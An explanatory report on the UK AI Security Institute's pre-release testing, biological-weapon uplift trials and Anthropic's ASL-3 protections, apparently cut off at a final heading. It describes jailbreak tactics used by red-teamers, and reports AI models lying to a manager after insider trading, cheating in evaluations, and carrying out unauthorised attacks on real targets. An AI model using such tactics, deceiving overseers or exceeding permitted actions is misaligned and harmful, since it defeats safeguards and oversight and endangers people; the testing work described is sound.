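The text of the order gives the critics some support. It covers discrimination, workers and privacy at length, but those parts mostly instruct federal agencies. When Biden used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report their test results, he named biological weapons, software flaws, influencing events through tools, and self-replication as the subjects. The order gives less support to the suspicion about smaller rivals. The general reporting threshold covered only companies that could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and the paperwork was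 a trivial cost for them. The order also didn't create a licensing system, which could have protected the leading labs much better.

Events after January 2025 count against the stronger claim that the US government cared about biological risk only because a network of funders had persuaded it to. Trump revoked Biden's order and had little sympathy for the people who had helped write it, but his officials kept agreements to test models for biological and chemical risks, and he included both subjects in his own accord with the labs. The labs took part in those discussions too, so this doesn't show that officials would have chosen the same risks without them. But governments had worried about biological and chemical weapons for decades before language models existed, so a company that told officials its product might soon help make one needed little help from philanthropists to get their attention.

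## The UK AI Safety Institute and testing before release

While the US government mostly asked labs to test their own models, the British government hired researchers to test them as well. It announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, and gave it £100 million, according to Computer Weekly. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body devoted to the safety of advanced AI. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

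### From a taskforce to an institute

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the UK taskforce in June 2023, the responsible department employed only one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. By September, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised his team "deep access" to their models, BusinessCloud reported.

In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) warned that a model that wrote software well could increase the threat from hackers, and that one that was good at biology could make biological attacks more likely. The taskforce wanted a neutral outsider to test for both abilities, since otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested their models for these dangers, so the main change the taskforce proposed was who would do the testing.

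Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, separate groups discussed misuse and loss of control. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the misuse group concluded that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. It called for companies and governments to test models together. The loss-of-control group thought that current systems were fairly easy to control, and that nobody had enough evidence to say whether this would stay true.

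On the second day, governments and companies agreed that new models needed rigorous assessment before and after release, and that governments had a role in making sure outsiders tested them. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as participants, together with companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government presented the agreement as the end of companies alone judging whether their models were safe.

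Hogarth (2024) wrote in *Third progress report* that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before release, but in the published statement the participants only recognise the importance of collaborating on tests. The statement doesn't specify which models a company must share, how much access testers get, or what should happen if a result is alarming.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explains why the government thought a state should do this work. Companies followed no common standard, and outsiders couldn't verify their results. Tests related to national security also required very sensitive knowledge that only governments had. The government said that the institute was not a regulator, would never declare a model safe, and would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

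### Why misuse meant weapons and hacking

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) set out the four areas it would test:

- misuse, meaning how far a model lowers the barriers for people who want to cause harm
- societal impacts, such as the effect of a model's advice on the people who use it
- autonomous systems, including a model's ability to copy itself, deceive people or build more capable models
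- safeguards, meaning how well a model's protections hold up when someone tries to get around them

Under misuse, the institute included only chemical and biological capabilities and cyberattacks. Its founding paper, three months earlier, had listed more subjects, including persuasion and large-scale disinformation. The institute explained that both remaining subjects could cause large-scale harm, and that it had started with plausible risks for which it had experts or could find partners who had them. In October 2024, its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* added that the institute also preferred subjects in which a government had special expertise, such as national security.

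This list probably reflects the state's existing expertise as well as the severity of the risks, since a large disinformation campaign could also do great damage. The state already employs specialists in weapons and hacking. The institute's advisory board, for example, included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

The institute could also draw on research from before the Bletchley summit, in which its staff put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models. Accuracy rose from about 5% in 2021 to 60% in 2023. The models often gave users much the same information as a web search. They sometimes did better because they could coach a user through a problem, but they were wrong often enough that they might leave a novice worse off.

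The summit also included demonstrations of misalignment. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, had a language model manage shares for a fictional company close to bankruptcy. The model acted on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time, and then often lied about it to its manager. The institute warned that this was a single example and didn't show how likely such behaviour was in the real world. The microbiology tests also had limits, but testers could repeat them on each new model and track the trend in scores.

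### The tests of May 2024

The institute published its first detailed results in May 2024 in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. The report covers five language models that the public could already use, and identifies them only by colour.

| Subject | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Over 600 private questions | Most models did about as well as experts |
| Hacking, school level | 83 public puzzles | The best models solved more than half |
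| Hacking, university level | 12 public puzzles | Occasional success with one type of puzzle |
| Short software tasks | Under an hour for a human expert | The two best models completed 20–40% |
| Long software tasks | Over four hours for a human expert | No model completed any |

Experts wrote the chemistry and biology questions, and the institute kept the questions private so that models couldn't have been trained on them. Some were phrased as a novice might ask them and contained a misconception that a good answer had to correct. Others covered niche topics or how to automate laboratory work with robots. People with doctorates or relevant work experience also answered the questions, with web access and up to an hour for each.

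This comparison is weaker than the number of questions makes it seem. Only two experts answered the basic biology questions, and three answered each of the chemistry and automation sets. Another language model marked the answers. It accepted fewer than 1% of those that human markers had judged wrong, but its marks often differed from theirs on partly correct answers. Matching the experts also didn't mean getting most answers right, since the AI Security Institute says people with doctorates average only 40–50% on its biology set.

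The hacking puzzles were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. The institute also wrote ten private puzzles, and the models did about as well on those, so they probably hadn't just memorised the public solutions. On the software tasks, the models often made small errors such as mistyped code. On the longer tasks, they started with good plans but didn't test their work properly.

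The results on safeguards were the most worrying. The institute asked four of the models openly harmful questions, some from a public collection and some private ones it had written itself. When asked directly, most models usually refused, although one answered up to 28% of the private questions. The testers then developed a simple jailbreak for each model, which put the question into a prepared template or rewrote it in a few steps that software could automate. One well-known trick of this kind is telling the model to begin its reply with "Sure, I'm happy to help". When the testers used the jailbreak five times on each question, every model complied at least once with almost every question.

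A jailbroken model might still give useless answers. To check, the institute applied the same jailbreaks to harmless questions on similar subjects and found that accuracy hardly fell. It didn't grade the harmful answers, but it is reasonable to infer from this result that they were accurate too.

The labs can't have been very surprised by the institute's findings, since OpenAI had published working jailbreaks when it launched GPT-4. The institute added a comparison of several models on the same questions, but it identified them only by colour, so the public couldn't tell which company's safeguards were worst. It gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model but didn't report how any of them responded.

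### The joint test of o1

By then the institute had also begun testing models before their release, and in April 2024 it agreed to do some of this testing with its American counterpart. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn, and then OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an early version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version. The early version had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers adjusted their own software on practice tasks, ran all the tests, fixed the remaining problems where they could, and ran all the tests again.

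The US institute used 40 hacking puzzles from professional competitions. o1 solved 45% of them within ten attempts, while the best of the four older models solved 35%. Experts from the National Security Agency helped review the models' approaches. The UK institute used 47 puzzles, most of them private. o1 solved 79% of those suited to someone with technical skills but little knowledge of security, and the latest Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90%.

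Claude solved 46% of the puzzles that required one to three years of professional experience. The report's summary also lists 46% for o1, but its results section lists 36%. By either figure, o1 did no better on these puzzles than Claude, which was already on sale.

The institutes published less about biology. The US institute tested o1 on a public set of multiple-choice questions. Without tools, o1 did worse than human experts on every topic except reading tables in research papers. The UK institute withheld all its biology results, so outsiders can't see the testing where a government's secret knowledge matters most.

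OpenAI received the institutes' initial findings before it released o1 on 5 December 2024. The institutes had compared o1 with earlier models at tasks that might help an attacker, but they didn't advise OpenAI on whether to release it. They stated that nobody should treat their results as a sign that the model was safe or ready for release. Their report was published about two weeks after the model's release. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results.

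The time available for testing limited what the company could learn. In an October 2024 article on its early lessons, the institute said its quickest automated tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, while extensive testing by experts or trials with human volunteers could take several more. The institute said it couldn't assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had.

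### Thresholds after Seoul

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea held a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish, before the next summit in France in February 2025, the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate protections. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

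In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote that 28 international partners had agreed that frontier models shouldn't have certain abilities without appropriate protections. The governments' statement named helping with chemical and biological weapons and evading human oversight. It therefore included both a misuse risk and a misalignment risk, as the US executive order had seven months earlier.

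The commitments added little for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had all published thresholds by then. They probably had more effect on Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which all published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline. But each company chose its own thresholds, and no government could punish a company for ignoring them.

### The AI Security Institute

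The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It said the new name reflected a focus on security risks, and it announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute's societal impacts team had already added criminal misuse to its work by October 2024.

Some older subjects became less prominent. In early 2024 the institute had described a test for class bias in which a language model gave career advice to a teenager interested in French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the teenager's parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they weren't. Since changing its name to the AI Security Institute, the institute has announced no similar study of bias on its blog. It has published research on fraud, cybercrime and AI-generated images of child sexual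 abuse.

The institute's research on misalignment grew after the name change. In 2025 it published a set of tests for self-replication, software for experiments on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, and a study of how to detect models that deliberately do badly in tests. By February 2026 a fund it runs with partners had £27 million for alignment research.

The institute's 2026 evaluations focused mainly on hacking. In the spring it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from beginning to end. In July it published a joint assessment with the Americans of Kimi K3, which found that the model was behind the leading US models at hacking. It returned to biology in October with two studies. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of openly published protein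 models worked, though further training might undo it. The other investigated whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological software from a published description. If they could, restricting access to the original would achieve less.

The hacking tests also found behaviour that nobody had asked for. In July the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. In September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software the target gets from somebody else. Earlier OpenAI models had done this less often.

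In one such failure, AI agents in a routine hacking test took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened its security and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. The institute had designed its hacking tests mainly to find out what a criminal could do with a model, but by 2026 they were also among its best sources of evidence on misalignment.

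### What the labs changed

OpenAI and Anthropic had begun testing for misuse before the taskforce existed, so evidence of the institute's influence has to come from what they did later. The best evidence is in two accounts that the companies published on the same day in September 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the company's protections against biological misuse that began that May. CAISI is the later name of the US institute. The British testers received versions of the models with some protections removed, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users for signs of misuse. OpenAI also switched off the system that would have banned the testers. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any forbidden request, and met with OpenAI's team about once a week.

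The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. One group of weaknesses let harmful material get in or out of the system without triggering any check. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing the product and to others by training its classifiers further. By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but their attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before that user found one.

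Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company let both governments' testers attack early versions of the classifiers it had built to block jailbreaks. Some attacks were very simple, such as falsely telling the classifier that a human had already reviewed the request, a weakness Anthropic then patched. Another jailbreak disguised harmful conversations in a code that the classifiers didn't recognise. Anthropic decided that a patch wouldn't be enough and redesigned the structure of its safeguards to deal with all attacks of that type.

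Both companies say findings by government testers led them to make these changes to their technical work, so the testing did much more than confirm what the labs already knew. The evidence is still one-sided, because the companies chose what to report and had good reason to praise governments that might regulate them. They gave no before-and-after figures. Anthropic also doesn't separate British findings from American ones, and NIST, the American institute's parent agency, claimed credit for the American work.

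Other testers might have found some of the same weaknesses. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns. But few outside testers would have had so much access, or experts in both biological weapons and attacks on AI systems.

In both cases the institute improved safeguards that the lab had already decided to build. There is no public example of a lab delaying a release, abandoning a model or starting a new line of research because of the institute's results. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic objected that the British and American institutes didn't use standard tests.

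The wider trend fits the companies' accounts. In December 2025, after testing more than 30 models over two years, the institute reported that its testers needed 40 times as long to break safeguards as they once had, according to MLex. They still broke the safeguards of every system they tested. The labs' own research must account for much of the improvement.

The 2026 test of GPT-5.5 showed how much still depended on a lab's cooperation. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the institute's testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

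## Trials of whether models help people make biological weapons

Safeguards against biological misuse are justified only if the model gives real help to someone who gets past them. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 with search engines was informal, and Anthropic's first biology tests relied on experts' judgement. Researchers then began running controlled trials, which compare people who have both a model and the internet with people who have only the internet.

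### How to calculate uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with existing resources such as a search engine. Researchers express it in two ways. If p_M is the share of people who succeed with a model and the internet, and p_I is the share who succeed with the internet alone, then:

- uplift as a difference is p_M − p_I
- uplift as a ratio is p_M ÷ p_I

A difference of 0, or a ratio of 1, means that the model didn't help. If a model raises the success rate from 1% to 3%, the difference is two percentage points and the ratio is 3. If it raises the rate from 50% to 52%, the difference is again two points, but the ratio is only 1.04. In both cases, the model would add 20 successes among 1,000 people who try.

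The ratio of success rates with and without a model can mislead. When almost nobody succeeds with the internet alone, one or two people can double or halve it. When many do, the ratio can't be large. If 25% succeed without a model, for example, it can't exceed 4, because at most 100% can succeed with one. Many trials score written answers instead of counting successes, and someone who scores twice as high isn't necessarily twice as likely to carry out a successful attack. Neither measure counts people who would never have tried without a model.

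### Two studies of written plans, 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND Corporation trial in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote attack plans. For each of the four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult, one team had only the internet and two teams also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Each researcher could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks.

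Four experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biology, and four others scored them for the practical side of the attack. RAND multiplied the two scores and took the square root, since an attack fails if either part is hopeless. A plan with a 9 for one and a 1 for the other therefore scored 3, rather than the average of 5.

The teams with models averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for the teams without. The difference had a p-value of 0.64, so if models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. No plan reached 7, the lowest mark RAND considered satisfactory.

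Scores among the internet-only teams alone ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, so differences between teams and scenarios could easily have hidden a modest effect of the models. The results of three extra teams showed how much a team's members mattered. Two teams with models but little knowledge of biology scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, skilled at jailbreaking, scored 5.24, the highest mark in the study, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success in biology mainly to careful reading of academic papers. The experts also didn't hold their final discussion for its plan, and that discussion had lowered the other plans' marks by more than half a point on average.

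One of the two models refused so many questions that the teams using it mostly went back to searching the web. RAND therefore measured only what the models added while their safeguards were on.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study with more people and shorter tasks. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had tested Anthropic's models, wrote five research tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different organism and process, so nobody could learn a complete method by taking part. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 marked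 the answers out of 10.

With GPT-4, the biologists' answers were 0.88 points more accurate and 0.82 points more complete, and the students' were 0.25 points more accurate and 0.41 points more complete. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

That verdict depended partly on OpenAI's statistical method. OpenAI tested each measure separately for each task and group. Among dozens of comparisons, a few will look significant by chance, so it required stronger evidence for each one. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without this correction.

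In the trial, each task took roughly 20 to 30 minutes, and people with GPT-4 were no faster than people without it. This result seems to conflict with OpenAI's earlier report that GPT-4 had saved some testers several hours, though those testers may have chosen much longer problems.

The experts and beginners used different versions of GPT-4, so the difference in their results doesn't establish that the model helped experts more. The biologists had a version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

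Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither study should be considered conclusive. That seems right, because one study had 12 teams and the other had 25 people per group, so only a very large effect would have been clear.

### Higher scores with newer models

Anthropic got a much stronger result a year later. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the trial for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had groups of 8 to 10 people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans.

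The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, according to *Claude 4*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report. The ratio is about 2.5, below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as the limit of acceptable risk.

The summary gives both averages as plus or minus 13 points. If that figure is the standard deviation, the typical spread between individuals, and each group had nine people, the true ratio could plausibly be between about 1.8 and 3.6. If it is a margin of error for the averages, the range is wider. A trial this small could show that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but not whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8.

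The better plans still had serious faults. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 4 and the smaller Claude 4 model both made "critical errors" that would have stopped many attackers. But experts who tested Opus 4 noted a substantially higher risk in some parts of the process.

Models had improved a lot since 2023, but this may not explain the whole change from RAND's result. RAND's teams had weeks to search the internet, and at least one model kept refusing their requests. Anthropic's participants had only two days and a model that didn't refuse, so the model could make a bigger difference to their results.

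Other labs did less of this work. The Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, even though OpenAI had done a study of GPT-4.

Two trials published in 2026 also found large effects on written or on-screen work. Anthropic ran a text-based virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview. The control group averaged 0.27 out of 1, and people using Mythos Preview as an agent averaged 0.68, according to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the safety report. The ratio is again about 2.5, but the Opus 4 trial used a different test, so the match doesn't mean that progress had stopped. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans written with Claude Opus 4.6.

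The other trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), tested novices on eight sets of on-screen biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models also did better than experts with only the internet.

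### The laboratory trial of 2025

Someone who lacks the laboratory skills to carry out a plan can make little use of it. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small trial of basic procedures in a real laboratory, with eight people, and saw no uplift from Claude. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Los Alamos National Laboratory began testing in July 2024 whether GPT-4o helped people with standard laboratory tasks.

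*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

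Using materials chosen to be safe, the participants attempted five tasks that resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, had to work out which materials to ask for, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used a model.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance that their main measure would be success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models did slightly worse, with an uplift of −1.4 percentage points and a success rate 0.79 times that of people without models.

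These figures depend on the nine participants who succeeded. If two more participants with models had finished, six of 77 would have succeeded and the ratio would have been 1.18. Because so few succeeded, the confidence interval for the observed ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The separate tasks give a better picture of where models helped.

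| Task | Difference, in percentage points | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | +4.2 | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells | +13.6 | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | +6.3 | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

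The absolute difference between the groups was largest for growing cells. The ratio was largest for measuring RNA, because few people in either group managed it. The interval for every ratio includes 1, which would mean no difference between the groups. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gain in growing cells was statistically significant, though the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

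Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They used the effect on each task to help estimate the effect on the others, and allowed for differences in participants' ability. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated a ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the AI models helped at all.

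The ratios of 0.79 and 1.42 can both be correct. The ratio of 0.79 is based on the nine people who completed all three core tasks, while 1.42 draws on every success and failure in the trial, including 95 successes at growing cells. The statistical model that produced 1.42 gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks together, because the better results elsewhere in the trial outweigh the few completions. The interval around 0.79 runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so it also includes 1.42. Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.

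Neither number shows that models make no difference. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks proved much harder. At the observed rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is still strong evidence against the 21.6-point gain they expected, because the interval for the difference extends only to +6.9 points.

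Neither number shows that models help. The estimate of 1.42 came from an analysis the team chose after the main result, and its interval includes no effect and some harm. Other results suggest a modest benefit, but they also come from small numbers and exploratory analysis. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and people with models were ahead at 21 of them. They also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

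The trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to do all three, so even a precise ratio from this trial wouldn't measure how much a model helps someone make a weapon.

### Why written tests and laboratory tests disagree

Anthropic's written trial and the laboratory trial both used Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why one found a large effect and the other didn't. Part of the disagreement could come from manual steps that the model doesn't help with. For example, a project might need correct information and then a manual step at which one novice in ten succeeds. If a model raises the chance of getting the information right from 25% to 63% but doesn't help with the manual step, overall success rises from 2.5% to 6.3%. The ratio is still about 2.5, but the difference shrinks from 38 percentage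 points to less than 4. In groups of 77, about two people would succeed without the model and five with it, a difference that a trial could easily miss.

This is unlikely to be the full explanation, since 2.5 is barely inside Hong's interval. People in a laboratory can also learn without a model. Participants had eight weeks, could repeat failed attempts and could watch videos of others doing the work. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

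Written tests also let a model do more of the task. A participant can copy its answer into a plan, and OpenAI suspected that the higher marks for completeness might partly reflect GPT-4's tendency to write long answers. In the on-screen trial by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were sometimes making the results worse. In a laboratory, the novice has to ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and do the work. Two-fifths of the people with access to models in Hong's trial never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and those who used models most were no more successful at growing cells.

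Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory, where one wrong ingredient can ruin an experiment, than in a written plan, which a grader can mark highly if it is mostly right. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People using them first requested materials sooner, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate as people without them.

Multiple-choice tests are even further from laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly passed experts and approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests. These tests therefore no longer provide the reassurance they did when models scored low.

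### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that anything a model can explain about biological weapons is already public. OpenAI's study partly supports them. The company was surprised by how much dangerous material its participants found online, and thought that attackers were more likely to be limited by a lack of laboratory access and expertise than by a lack of information. Bioterrorism is also rare. RAND counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and at least half of the 36 killed nobody.

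Anthropic pointed out that the internet is full of contradictory advice and that a website can't help when an experiment goes wrong. In the later written trials, the control groups had internet access and did much worse than participants who also had a model. This is evidence against the claim that models add nothing to a search engine, though it doesn't show that an attack became more likely.

A stronger objection is that the real barrier is manual skill. According to DailyAI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in November 2023 that a model might save someone time searching but that the hard laboratory work would remain. Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

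The laboratory trial only partly supports the sceptics' view. Nearly everyone failed to complete the core tasks, so the barrier is real. But 55% of the people without models learned to grow cells, a skill that experts had expected to require a teacher. Assembling DNA was much harder, but the models' errors there were in analysing sequences and choosing materials, which people do on a computer rather than by hand. The need for manual skill may therefore protect the public less than sceptics think, and better models could remove some of the difficulties that stopped people in 2025.

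Sceptics were also right that the early evidence lacked a proper baseline. Several groups had shown that models would give dangerous information, but when OpenAI published its trial in January 2024, the only study it could cite that compared models with the internet was RAND's. Some later work has the same problem. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded from examples that models could already guide motivated people to develop biological weapons. Their examples can show that models give guidance, but measuring how much that guidance adds requires a comparison group.

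### Precaution before proof

The labs reply that they shouldn't wait for proof. Anthropic accepts that a biological attack with AI help is unlikely, but argues that a virus could spread far beyond its first victims and that the necessary equipment and materials have become cheaper and easier to get. It said it gave Opus 4 stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons.

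OpenAI argued that the usual statistical tests are designed to avoid false alarms, such as approving a drug that doesn't work. With a weapon, missing a danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. A company that acted only on statistically significant results from small trials would miss most moderate effects.

This is a good argument for narrow safeguards with few drawbacks. If a filter blocks a small class of questions and few legitimate biologists notice, even a small reduction in the chance of a pandemic could justify it. The argument is weaker for measures with large drawbacks, because no trial can rule out a very small increase in risk, and precaution alone doesn't determine how far to go. OpenAI admitted that nobody knew how much uplift would be dangerous. Anthropic did set a limit of 2.8 for judging its trial, though the limit applied to scores for a written plan.

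The labs acted on experts' warnings and on how fast models were improving, without waiting for proof from trials. Anthropic and OpenAI published their thresholds before the results of the first two trials came out in January 2024. Those results were mostly reassuring, but Google DeepMind still published its own biological thresholds that May.

AI labs helped pay for better evidence through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that partly funded Hong's trial. Staff from several labs advised on the trial's design but did not control it. However, laboratory trials are slow to produce results. This one ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, the same month Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6. No laboratory trial with models from 2026 seems to have been published since, so an AI lab deciding whether to release a new model still has to rely mainly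 on written tests.

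## When models reached the thresholds, 2025–2026

Anthropic faced this decision with Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Its trial of written attack plans had found that the model helped, but the trial was too small to show whether the help exceeded the company's limit. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy required stronger protections if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one, so an unclear result weighed in favor of stronger protections.

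This rule set a deadline for Anthropic's misuse research. The company couldn't sell Opus 4 until its filters, monitoring and defences against theft were working, unless it could show that the model was well below the threshold.

### Why Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3

By 2025, Anthropic defined its ASL-3 weapons threshold as the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company's previous top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below this threshold not to need ASL-3 protections. But the model had improved on proxy tasks for weapons work, and Anthropic expected its next models to come close to the threshold.

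Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of those tasks, including ones about acquiring a virus. Its behavior in sessions with experts was also more worrying. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed "qualitatively differently" from anything they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released with it, improved much less and did not approach the threshold.

None of this proved that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic said it was still investigating, that such judgements take longer as models get close to a threshold, and that it might return Opus 4 to the weaker ASL-2 protections if they turned out to be enough. After releasing 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to give its next top model the stronger protections regardless, because it wanted them ready before it needed them and expected to need practice in running them.

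Outsiders can't easily assess a decision made as a precaution. Anthropic never claimed that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, so there was no claim to check. The company did have to rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level up, and said it had.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum the day the news came out, accused the company of retreating from its promises just as they began to matter. Anthropic had revised its policy on 14 May, shortly before the release.

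### What the level required

The company also put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft, mainly by sophisticated non-state attackers. Many of these controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights, were standard practice at careful companies.

As one security control, Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the computers that hold its models' weights. A large model's weights are a very large file, so the limit makes them slow to steal. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes per second, a thief who had already broken in would need about 28 hours to copy them, which would give the security team time to notice the traffic. At one megabyte per second, the theft would take more than 11 days. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it still had to improve its defences against sophisticated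 insiders.

The rest of the work concerned people who use the model in the ordinary way. Anthropic's biosecurity advisers thought a model would mostly contribute to an attack by helping the attacker repeatedly over a long process, so the company concentrated on universal jailbreaks. An attacker who has to invent a new trick for every question will make slow progress and give the company many chances to notice. A universal jailbreak removes both obstacles because the same trick works across questions. Anthropic did not try to stop people from extracting single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

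### Classifiers trained from written rules

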